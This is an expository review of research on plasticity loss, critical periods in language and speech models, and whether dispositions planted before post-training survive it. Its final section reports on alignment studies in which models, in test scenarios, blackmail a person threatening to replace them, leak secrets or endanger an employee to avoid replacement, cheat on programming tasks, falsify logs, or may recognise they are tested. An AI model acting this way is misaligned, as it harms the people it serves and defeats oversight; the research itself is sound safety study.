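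Units can also become redundant. The effective rank of a layer is roughly the number of independent patterns in its activity. If 500 of a layer's 512 units respond in nearly the same way, its effective rank is low, and the network has few distinct features to use in learning a new task, even though every unit is active.

The last common explanation is sharp curvature of the loss. For a single weight w with loss ½hw², where h is the curvature, one step of gradient descent gives

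w ← (1 − ηh)w

The weight settles only if the curvature h is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that, each step overshoots by more than the last. A learning rate that worked early in training can therefore be too large once the curvature has increased.

Each remedy acts mainly on one of these causes. Weight decay stops the weights from growing. Layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to a layer's units so that they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, makes units less likely to become stuck. The noise in shrink and perturb makes redundant units differ again. Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, finds units whose output hardly affects the next layer and gives them new random incoming weights. It also sets their outgoing weights to zero so that the change does not disrupt what the network already does. Replacing about one unit per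 200 updates in a layer of 512 was enough to prevent the decline on CIFAR-100.

None of these causes explains every case. For each of weight size, rank and the number of inactive units, *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) constructed some problems where a higher value went with better learning and others where it went with worse learning. Lyle and colleagues therefore combined remedies, and found that weight decay and layer normalisation together worked best on image tasks. Their networks tended to improve over 20 successive tasks. But in reinforcement learning, weight decay interfered with training, so they used layer normalisation alone.

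### The same decline in language models

Language models already use weight decay and layer normalisation, which might preserve their plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 to 314 million weights (excluding word embeddings) on eight languages in turn, for up to 48 cycles of 5 billion tokens per language. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

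All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The smallest got slower from the first cycle on, while one with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. The changes were small. The largest model's average loss while learning Vietnamese fell by just over 1.5% before starting to rise again. Each model was compared with itself after one cycle, so the results don't show that a fresh network would have learned Vietnamese faster.

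The learning rate was constant apart from a short warm-up for each language, so a falling rate cannot explain the decline. Switching between languages cannot explain it either, because three small models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages also became worse at learning. The decline did not consistently track weight size, inactive units or the behaviour of the attention layers. In one model, for instance, the weights shrank while learning got worse.

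Larger models kept their plasticity for longer. The onset of the decline roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.827

where P is the number of weights and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling the size of a model delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion it gives about 9 trillion. These are long extrapolations from small models.

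Developers can also choose settings that preserve plasticity. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including avoiding harmful answers. The best results came from more weight decay than the usual 0.1. For a model trained on 140 tokens per weight, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss but 0.3 gave better reasoning after fine-tuning, so a developer who looked only at pretraining loss would have picked the less adaptable model.

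### When longer pretraining makes a model fragile

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on the same conversations, choosing the best learning rate for each.

More pretraining always helped before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a test of school science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did roughly as well as one with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining, though "catastrophic" seems too strong for a loss of 2% or 3%. They did not find the effect in a model with 7 billion weights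 trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The proposed mechanism is that pretraining makes a model increasingly sensitive to changes in its weights. Springer and colleagues trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added the same amount of random noise to each. The noise harmed models more the longer they had been pretrained. Up to a point, models with more pretraining still performed better after the noise was added, but beyond that point the additional damage outweighed the improvement from pretraining.

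They explain this with a linear network that learns strong features before weak ones, like those of Kleinman and colleagues. In the idealised case, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the loss after noise by

(2dγ² − σ)σ

where d is the number of inputs and γ the size of the noise. The new feature removes σ² of error, but it also gives the noise something else to damage, at a cost of 2dγ²σ. With 100 inputs and noise of 0.1, the threshold 2dγ² is 2. Learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 3, while learning one of strength 1 raises it by 1. The later a feature comes, the weaker it is, so long training eventually adds features that cost more than they are worth.

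An overtrained model is fragile because new training too easily disrupts the abilities it already has. For example, learning to hold a conversation damages its knowledge of science. A model that resisted change would instead keep its old abilities and fail to acquire new ones. An overtrained model can still learn the new task well. When Springer and colleagues taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about pictures, longer pretraining did not harm performance on that task, but it did increase the damage to other abilities.

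The main reply, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), attributes the fragility mostly to the falling learning rate. During training, the curvature of the loss tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stay near that value. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises this limit tenfold, so the model can move into a region of much higher curvature, where the same fine-tuning step does more damage.

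Two models made this testable because their learning rate, unusually, stayed constant for most of pretraining and fell only at the end. In both, sensitivity to noise was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues also measured forgetting after fine-tuning in one of the models, SmolLM3, and it jumped at the same point. Token count alone would not produce such a jump. But the evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, and Springer and colleagues' small models still behaved differently depending on token count, even though all of them ended with a learning rate of zero. Both the schedule and the amount of training probably matter.

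Developers can reduce the damage at several stages. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a higher peak learning rate and a shorter final decay during pretraining both reduce forgetting, even when they make the base model slightly worse. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning at a lower learning rate preserves more of the model's abilities for the same fit to the new data. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that long pretraining did less harm to OLMo-1B checkpoints when fine-tuning moved gradually from pretraining to instruction data, or mixed in some pretraining text throughout. Gradual relabelling similarly reduced the harm to Lyle and colleagues' image networks.

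Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat overtraining as another case of plasticity loss, and note that their formula predicts a decline in OLMo-1B at about the right time. The match could be a coincidence, because they measured slower learning, while Springer and colleagues mostly measured forgetting. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as *more* plastic, because they pick up new features and lose old ones more readily. The formula puts the onset for a model the size of Llama-3-8B at about 10 trillion tokens, and Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion, so the predicted onset is within the range of real training runs.

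If dispositions behave like the abilities in these experiments, long pretraining followed by a falling learning rate would make them easier to overwrite, including good ones that developers hoped to keep. But the overtraining studies tested knowledge and instruction-following, and a tendency that shows up across many situations might not be as fragile.

### Are larger networks less bound by early data?

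Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, measured primacy bias directly in networks of different sizes. They trained simple networks with two hidden layers on small pictures of digits, clothes or Japanese characters. For the first 30,000 updates, one network received random labels and another the correct ones. Both then made 120,000 further updates, three-quarters of them with correct labels and the rest with a new set of random ones. The measure is

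Δ = (final error after random labels first) − (final error after correct labels first)

Narrow networks had a large Δ. It fell steeply as the networks became wider, and in the widest it was close to zero.

By the end, networks of every size had largely forgotten the early random labels, so early training was still hurting the narrow ones even though it no longer showed in their answers. Harwani and Zheng think the cause is competition for units. In narrow networks, the units most active on the early data were often also the most active on the later task, while wide networks had enough units to use mostly different ones. This overlap fell along with Δ, although less clearly when they counted only the most active 1% of units.

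Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. The first half of each run was either English or something else (code, mathematics, German or Finnish), and the second half was three-quarters English for all models. At all three sizes, models that began with something else ended with a clearly higher loss on English. The image experiments showed primacy bias disappearing in larger models, but these did not. They attribute this to having increased the training data along with model size, which left the larger models with no more spare capacity than the smaller ones.

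A simpler explanation for the gap is that the English-first models trained on more English, which made up seven-eighths of their updates but only three-eighths of the others'. Harwani and Zheng say that the runs were long enough for the loss to level off, but the largest model was trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, or 1.4 bytes per weight. The usual recommendation is about 20 tokens per weight, and a token is typically several bytes. With so little training, more English would probably have helped whenever it came. The data per weight also fell as the models grew, which makes it harder to argue that the largest lacked capacity.

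The proposed remedy has a similar complication. Throughout training, it replaces 30% of updates with samples from a fixed tenth of the English text. This lowered the loss on English in every test, but more practice on English would be expected to do that. It also lowered the combined loss on English and the other material, even though the models saw less of the other material. Seeing some of the later data early may therefore help a model learn both.

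The image experiments are still a reason for caution about results from small networks. A narrow network may retain the effects of early training only because it lacks the capacity to absorb later training, and a model with ample capacity might not retain them. However, size relative to the data seems to matter more than size alone, and developers now train even large language models on trillions of tokens. Spare capacity also doesn't always prevent lasting effects, since early blur harmed Pawlak's residual network, which had far more weights than training pictures.

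## Do language and speech models have a critical period for language?

People who begin a language late usually end up worse at it, either because their brains have matured or because their first language has become entrenched. A model doesn't mature, so if long training on a first language makes it worse at learning a second, the cause must be the earlier learning. The closest thing to maturation in a network is a learning rate that falls on a fixed schedule, making the network less able to change, but experimenters can control that too.

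Researchers look for two effects. The first is that people who start learning a second language later learn it less well. The second is that children who lose contact with their first language can forget it completely, as the Korean adoptees in France did, while adults who emigrate rarely forget theirs.

### Starting a second language late

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of text model from scratch: GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing tokens. Both have roughly 130 million weights. The main experiments paired English with German, a close relative, or with Finnish, an unrelated language. Each language had 600 million tokens of subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles.

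Some models alternated between English and either German or Finnish for six epochs, like a child in a bilingual home. Others trained on German or Finnish for six epochs and then on English alone for six. Both groups received the same amount of English, so only its timing differed.

Models that started English late did as well in English as models trained on both languages at once, or slightly better, at predicting text, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and a set of comprehension tasks. When the researchers extended training to 48 epochs per language, which delayed English much further, the two groups performed nearly equally.

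The comparison somewhat favours the late starters, because they could stop training on their first language while the simultaneous learners had to maintain both. A third group kept training on the first language while learning English, much as most adult immigrants keep using theirs. Compared with dropping the first language, this made GPT-2's English worse but RoBERTa's better.

Models trained only on English did best of all, but they had read twice as much English, so their advantage may not mean that two languages interfere with each other. Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, removed this difference by training some models on 50 million words of English conversation and others on the same amount of English plus 50 million words of Spanish, Chinese or Dutch. The bilingual models were just as good at English, and even adding Spanish with its words in random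 order did them little harm.

When Constantinescu and colleagues trained models on English and then switched to German or Finnish, the models rapidly lost almost all their English. Training on the first language for 48 epochs before the switch did not prevent a large loss, but continuing to train on it alongside the second language prevented the loss completely. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern, with error on the first language rising sharply after an abrupt switch and staying high.

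In *Probing for experience-driven critical period effects in a large language model*, Muller, Li Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the specific grammar rules used in studies of human learners, because broad tests could miss a critical period that affects only some rules. They mostly found no human-like effect, though learning varied from rule to rule.

Starting a second language late may still change how the first language influences it. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained each model on one of 15 first languages and added English at different points. Before testing a model on an English sentence, they showed it the translation in its first language. When English was added later, the translation helped models less in choosing the grammatical version of the sentence, but it still misled models whose first language was very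 different from English. But the models that started English later also saw less of it overall, so their weaker English might explain the result.

The main reservation about the text experiments is their learning rate schedule. Constantinescu and colleagues lowered the learning rate during the first language and restarted it for the second, which is standard practice but may have restored plasticity artificially. In Pawlak's image experiments, a similar restart removed most of the lasting damage from blur. A model might therefore learn a late language less well if the learning rate kept falling, but the cause would be the schedule, not knowledge of another language.

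### Making a model less plastic

To see whether reduced plasticity would produce the human pattern, the same team used elastic weight consolidation, a method for stopping networks from forgetting old tasks. It adds a penalty to the loss on the second language:

L(w) = L₂(w) + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L₂ is the ordinary loss on the second language, wᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of first-language training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the Fisher information for weight i, which measures how sensitive the model's first-language predictions are to changes in that weight.

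The penalty estimates how much a change in the weights damages the first language. At the end of first-language training, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so a small change in a weight raises the loss roughly in proportion to the curvature times the square of the change. Fisher information approximates this curvature. With λ at 20, changing a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.2 if its Fisher information is 1, but only 0.0002 if it is 0.001. Weights that have little effect on the first language can therefore change with little penalty.

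The models showed both human effects together, keeping much of their first language and learning the second much less well. Training for 48 epochs did not help because performance in the second language levelled off early, similar to how many adult learners stop improving.

A strong penalty preserved the first language but almost prevented the model from learning the second. Keeping performance on the first language at its original level raised the loss on the second by about 1.5, so the model typically gave the correct token a probability about 4.5 times lower. Constantinescu and colleagues chose a penalty that made the model about equally good at both languages. They did not fit the penalty to human data, so the resemblance to human learners is only qualitative.

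The penalty in preference training is similar, although it usually restricts changes in a model's outputs rather than its weights. If an early disposition survives preference training, this may be partly because the developers penalised large changes, rather than because the disposition had become hard to change.

A built-in schedule can also help a model learn. Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, imitated the growth of children's working memory by making it hard for a small model to attend to distant words at first, then relaxing the limit during training. After training on 5 million words of speech to children, the model scored 62.2% on a grammar test, compared with 56.5% for a model with no limit and 56.8% for one with a constant limit. However, accuracy on sentences with omitted words fell from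 73% to 43%. The experiment shows that gradually increasing memory can help with learning a first language, but it had no late learners, so it doesn't show whether a late start does harm.

A preliminary study by Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, compared the internal activity of very small bilingual models trained with and without elastic weight consolidation. It used one training run per condition and did not vary when training on the second language began, so it did not test for a critical period.

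### Learning from sound

Children learn language from speech, and an accent is often the clearest sign that someone learned a language late. Koga, Kando and Miyao therefore trained HuBERT, a speech model, on recordings of parents talking to young children (*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, 2025). HuBERT learns from untranscribed audio by grouping similar sounds into categories and predicting the categories of hidden stretches.

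They saved ten copies of each model at different points between 5,000 and 120,000 updates on its first language, then trained every copy for 120,000 updates on the second. One language was English and the other was Japanese or French. To test a model's English, they played it two syllables, such as "dig" and "dog", and checked which one it represented as closer to a different speaker's "dig".

Models that started their second language later did as well as those that started earlier, or better. None matched a model trained only on English, and those with the least first-language training did particularly badly. The method may explain this, because HuBERT's sound categories for the second language came from the copy of the model that had just been trained on the first, and a copy with only 5,000 updates probably produced poor categories. An advantage for late starters could therefore come more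 from better categories than from the second language being easier to learn.

Longer training on the first language also did not protect it. Models that switched from English to Japanese or French late lost accuracy in English, while those that switched early improved in English even though they were now training only on the new language. But the late switchers had learned more English before the switch, so they had more to lose. The results are evidence against entrenchment in either language, but they do not show that longer training makes a language easier to forget.

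### A simulated adoption

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues looked inside speech models for traces of a forgotten language. People adopted from abroad as children often remember nothing of their first language, but some studies have found that they relearn its sounds unusually quickly. Brain scans of French speakers adopted from China also showed responses to Mandarin that resembled those of people who still spoke it. Many researchers attribute these traces to a biological critical period, and the team wanted to know whether a network without one would show them too.

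Researchers trained speech recognizers on French, German and English, with about 1,000 hours of recordings for each language. A recognizer has an encoder, which turns sound into an internal representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into text. In one typical case, a model transcribed about 86% of words correctly after 8,400 training updates on German. It was then trained only on French.

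The learning rate rose over the first 12,000 updates and then stayed constant, so a falling learning rate did not preserve what the model had learned from German. The switch to French came before the rate peaked, so the model took smaller steps on German than it later took on French.

The adopted model learned French easily, reaching 80% accuracy with 30% fewer French updates than a model that started from random weights. Their final accuracies were almost identical, at 93.6% and 93.7%. The adopted model did this without a learning-rate restart, so a restart is not necessary for a late language to succeed.

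German disappeared from the model's behaviour within 4,000 updates. The team measured this by connecting the changing encoder to the original German decoder and testing how well the pair predicted the next piece of text. Accuracy fell to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% the decoder achieved with scrambled input. This does not prove that the encoder had lost the information, which might have remained in a form the old decoder could no longer read.

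The team therefore froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on each of its 12 layers to identify German speech sounds. The adopted model did better than a French-only model in layers 1 to 4, which process basic features of sound, and somewhat better in layers 5 to 8. It had no advantage in the top layers.

Another test measured which of 500 German recordings each layer of the models represented similarly. In the lowest layers, the adopted model remained closer to a German-only model than a French-only model was. This resemblance stopped fading after about 15,000 updates of French. On average, it was strongest when the model had received about 5,000 to 6,700 updates of its first language, and it declined slightly with longer early training.

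Part of the trace was not specific to German. A control model trained on English and then French also organised German recordings more like a German model, presumably because English and German share many sound features. The team measured a trace of 8.3% for the model previously trained on German and 6.3% for the control, with widely overlapping error margins.

### Relearning the lost language

Relearning separated the two explanations more clearly. A learner that has forgotten something may still relearn it faster than a beginner learns it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described this effect, which researchers call savings, in 1885.

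The adopted model returned to 70% accuracy in German in 14.3% fewer updates than the French-only model, and 12.8% fewer than the control that had begun with English. If the French-only model needed 1,000 updates, the adopted model would need 857 and the control about 983. Starting with English saved less than 2% of the updates, so nearly all the benefit came from early exposure to German, even though the two models' traces had looked similar.

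To find out which layers were responsible for the advantage, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between adopted and French-only models. They trained each hybrid on French for 2,000 updates so that the swapped layers could adjust to their neighbours, then trained it on German. Swapping the lowest four layers reduced the adopted model's advantage the most. In the abstract, they report that the advantage disappeared, but in the introduction they claim only that the swap removed a significant fraction of it. Either way, this is stronger evidence than a resemblance between layers, because it shows that the early layers affect later learning.

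Their explanation is that higher layers depend on lower ones. Changing how a network detects basic sounds could disrupt everything built on them, so it reuses its early sound detectors and changes the higher layers instead. This would also fit a finding that Korean-born adoptees in Sweden were better than other Swedes at distinguishing Korean sounds, but worse at judging Korean grammar. The speech experiment did not test grammar, though, and its three languages are fairly closely related.

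The trace was useful but small, because a model that needs 857 updates instead of 1,000 still has to relearn most of the language. If a disposition left a similar trace, a model that had lost a bad habit would relearn it somewhat faster than a model that had never had it would learn it, but the habit would not have remained intact and hidden in the model.

### What follows for human critical periods

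Ordinary models reproduce some of the human pattern, and reducing their plasticity reproduces more of it.

| Effect in people | Ordinary models | With elastic weight consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| A later start leads to a worse second language | No | Second language much worse |
| Adults keep a first language they no longer use | No, models forget it | Partly kept |
| A language lost in childhood leaves a trace that speeds relearning | Yes, in a speech model | Not tested |

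The results contradict the strong claim that any successful learner will develop a critical period for a second language. One could object that these models were not successful enough, since GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence in about 75% of pairs, whereas people agree with the test's answers 89% of the time. Older simulations did find entrenchment, but they used very small networks, and Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that their own models had enough spare capacity to avoid it. That explanation would fit the image experiments in which early training harmed narrow networks much more than wide ones. A brain with less spare capacity might still become entrenched through learning alone.

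These findings don't show that human critical periods must be biological. Koga and colleagues consider their results consistent with an innate mechanism. Constantinescu and colleagues do too, but they call their results only weak evidence for one. Maturation is just one of many differences between people and text models. For example, an adult who emigrates may continue to think in their first language, and in the models, continued practice in the first language was enough to preserve it.

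Plantinga and colleagues appear to conclude the opposite, arguing that experience should be the default explanation and that anyone proposing a biological one must show what it adds. The disagreement is smaller than it seems because the studies measured different things. Lasting traces of a lost language can arise without maturation, since they appear in a network with no scheduled loss of plasticity. It is harder to explain by learning alone why late learners do worse and why adults retain their first language, and biology remains a plausible cause of both.

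The simulated adoption also lacks the comparison needed to establish a critical period, because the lost language always came first and only the length of exposure varied. A model that learned French, then spent 8,400 updates on German and then returned to French might keep just as much German. If it did, the trace would show that networks retain something of whatever they learn for long enough, whether or not they learn it early.

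## Do dispositions planted before post-training survive it?

The language experiments tested whether a skill survives later training. Researchers have tested dispositions in a similar way, by planting a tendency in a language model before post-training and checking whether it remains afterwards.

### Four models with different reading about AI

Much of what people write about AI, in fiction and in research on its dangers, describes machines that deceive their makers or seize power. Tice and colleagues suspected that a language model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave, then behaves that way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the intentions or interests of the people the model should serve.

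The team trained four models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. One model received this text unfiltered. For another, the team removed most discussion of AI with a blocklist, which flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two received the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. These were written in forms such as news articles, film plots and research papers. The AI behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

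The test questions posed the same kind of choice. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The team wrote the synthetic documents from 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They wrote none for another 1,503 questions, to test whether any effect would carry over. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the questions the documents covered.

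| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. Good examples also cut the base model's rate from 40% to 6% on questions they didn't cover. Bad examples had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on the others.

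After identical post-training, the model with good examples was still far ahead of the ordinary one. The gap between the two base models was 35.5 points. The gap after post-training depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. It was 21.7 points with no system prompt (61% of the original gap), 24.2 with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, and 28.6 with "You are an AI assistant" (81%). The last figure may be the fairest comparison, because the base models had also received a prompt telling them that they were an AI.

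However, this post-training did little to oppose the planted tendency. Its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Without a system prompt, post-training did not change the rate for the model with filtered text and slightly raised it for the model with good examples. But it removed most of the differences between the models on a personality questionnaire covering narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness.

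Developers can also reach low rates of misaligned action without planting anything of this kind. The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 13% of the time with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, and its predecessor did so 8% of the time. Both went through more extensive training than Tice and colleagues had the resources for.

### The model that read about bad AIs

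The result for the model with bad examples is harder to explain. It began as the worst of the four but ended up better than the ordinary model (21% versus 34%). If a planted disposition simply persisted, this model should have stayed worse.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes the behaviour easier for post-training to target. A model trained on many documents about deceptive machines may represent deception more clearly, so post-training can counter it more precisely. But part of the improvement came before post-training. The model's misaligned choices fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, though the share of documents about bad AIs had not changed, and the team found no obvious mistake in the set-up to explain this. The explanation would also have to account for timing, because models that received such documents only late in base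 training stayed worse than the ordinary model.

Chance may have played some part, because each version took about 20,000 GPU hours and the team therefore trained only one of each. Their margins of error reflect differences between question formats, not between training runs. A gap of 24 points is unlikely to be an accident of a single run, but a gap of 13 points in a direction that nobody predicted could more easily be one.

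The test also only required the models to choose between two labelled options, which is much simpler than acting well during a complicated task. Models of this size cannot manage such tasks. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily.

### A larger model and reasoning training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test that addressed several of these limits. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that works through problems in writing before answering. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs. They did not train a third copy on either set.

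All three copies then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

On the original two-option questions, the copies finished in the expected order: the copy with good examples did best and the copy with bad examples did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three copies did much better overall. The differences shrank further on the questions that the documents did not cover.

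The order did not hold in more realistic conversations. The researchers used seven tests, including one built from ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception and one in which a model can blackmail a person who threatens to replace it. On five of them, the copies with good examples and the copies with bad examples did about equally well. Good examples led to less blackmail, but bad examples led to better results on a test of concern for human well-being.

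In agentic tests, where a model carries out a task over many steps, the three copies were indistinguishable on average. Some of these tests were programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The copy with good examples was the best of the three at some tasks, such as not falsifying logs, and the worst at another, which involved checking long documents.

OpenAI also found that the model trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the copy trained without them on every conversational test. The researchers suggest that the documents made AI misbehaviour more salient, however the AI in them behaved. A model trained on many stories about AIs blackmailing engineers may recognise a similar situation more readily, even if the AIs in the stories went through with it. It might also recognise that it is being tested, which would improve its score without improving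 its behaviour elsewhere. The researchers did not control for this.

The salience explanation may also account for some of the earlier result. Under the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, misaligned choices fell from 34% to 21% with bad examples and to 9% with good ones. At face value, about half of the benefit of good examples came from reading about such situations at all, and the other half from how the AIs in them behaved. This rough division relies on single training runs, and it would not hold for models that received the documents late.

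The creators of the documents viewed OpenAI's results more favourably. They replied that they had spent about three days on the dataset, to answer a narrow question, and that better documents might do more. They stressed that differences on questions close to the documents had survived heavy reinforcement learning. But they accepted that it is harder to produce good conduct in agentic tasks from descriptions of behaviour, and that most of the effect seemed to come from salience rather than from giving the model a particular character.

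The original model with good examples had also been trained on far more synthetic text. By the end of midtraining it had seen about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly 16 times the 340 million used for OpenAI's copy, and it was probably a much smaller model. OpenAI's researchers say that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

### Documents that explain the reasons

Anthropic got a more encouraging result with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution that describes Claude's intended character, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories included the reasons for the AIs' decisions, and many were about situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. In a test where the model could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, the blackmail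 rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to several versions of a small Claude model. The versions already trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage throughout, and reinforcement learning improved them further.

This reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming. The two results are therefore compatible, since a planted tendency may last when later training supports it and fade when later training concerns something else. However, the documents, models and tests also differed.

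Tice and colleagues tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. These did much less for their test results than documents about the specific dilemmas. Most of the text in a novel is about the plot and the other characters, and a model with 6.9 billion weights may be too weak to apply an example from a novel to a question about deceiving its developers.

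### The same fine-tuning, different values

Planted material can also affect what a model learns from post-training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that examples of good behaviour are usually consistent with more than one reason for it.

Li and colleagues illustrated this with cheese. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on conversations in which the assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. That preference could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. Li and colleagues wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter base model, each on documents about a different specification, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

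The copy with the affordability documents later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. When the researchers used the documents and general instruction data but left out the cheese conversations, the copies showed these values less strongly. The documents therefore influenced which disposition the model acquired during post-training, rather than installing a finished disposition that post-training failed to remove.

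Salience cannot easily explain this result, because the comparison is between two sets of documents with different content. If the documents had only drawn attention to values in general, the copies would not have diverged.

The researchers then tested a more serious behaviour, using a model that handled a company's email. The model found out that it might be replaced and could leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent this. Training on documents about a specification, followed by fine-tuning on ordinary single-question conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in the newer Qwen3-32B. The specification discussed why fear of termination can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

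Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. Fine-tuning alone therefore achieved most of the improvement for the newer model.

How much the documents helped also depended on the amount of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. A model trained on the documents needed between a tenth and a sixtieth as much fine-tuning data to do as well as one that wasn't. But for Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on enough examples with written reasoning brought the rate close to zero with or without the documents. Either the extra examples had made the documents unnecessary, or the test had become too easy to reveal a remaining difference.

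### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

Kleinman and colleagues' matrix experiments suggested that early tendencies would survive mainly where later data leaves several solutions open, and that a small amount of decisive data could remove them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) in effect tests this prediction on language models.

The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that favours qualified crews that have had less work that year. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who follow the charter, and another copy on the same amount about clerks who seek profit. They then trained both copies to do the job, using 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew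 was also the one the charter favoured.

When the researchers later tested the copies on cases where the motives conflicted, each copy usually acted on its planted motive. The charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) changed to show a clerk acting on the opposite motive. The charter copy now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

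A simple calculation helps explain how so few examples could matter so much. For an ideal reasoner deciding which motive lies behind a set of examples,

log-odds after = log-odds before + Σ log [P(example | charter) / P(example | profit)]

An example that fits both motives equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the 8,028 ambiguous examples add nothing to the log-odds. Moving from 90% to 13% is a change of about 4.1 in log-odds, which averages 0.025 for each of the other 164 examples. Gradient descent is not an ideal reasoner, so this shows only that the result is less strange than it looks from the ratio of tokens.

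Baines and colleagues found that the amount of planted text had much less influence than the composition of the fine-tuning data. This held across three models and a wide range of doses, up to a billion tokens.

The change did not appear in conversation, where the charter copy still showed knowledge of the charter, endorsed it, and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. A developer who asked the model about its values would have concluded that the planted disposition had survived, even though its crew assignments suggested the opposite.

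The planted rules also carried over only partly when nothing in fine-tuning contradicted them. In another experiment, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but the examples illustrated only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For a model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed clerks applying those two clauses with general descriptions.

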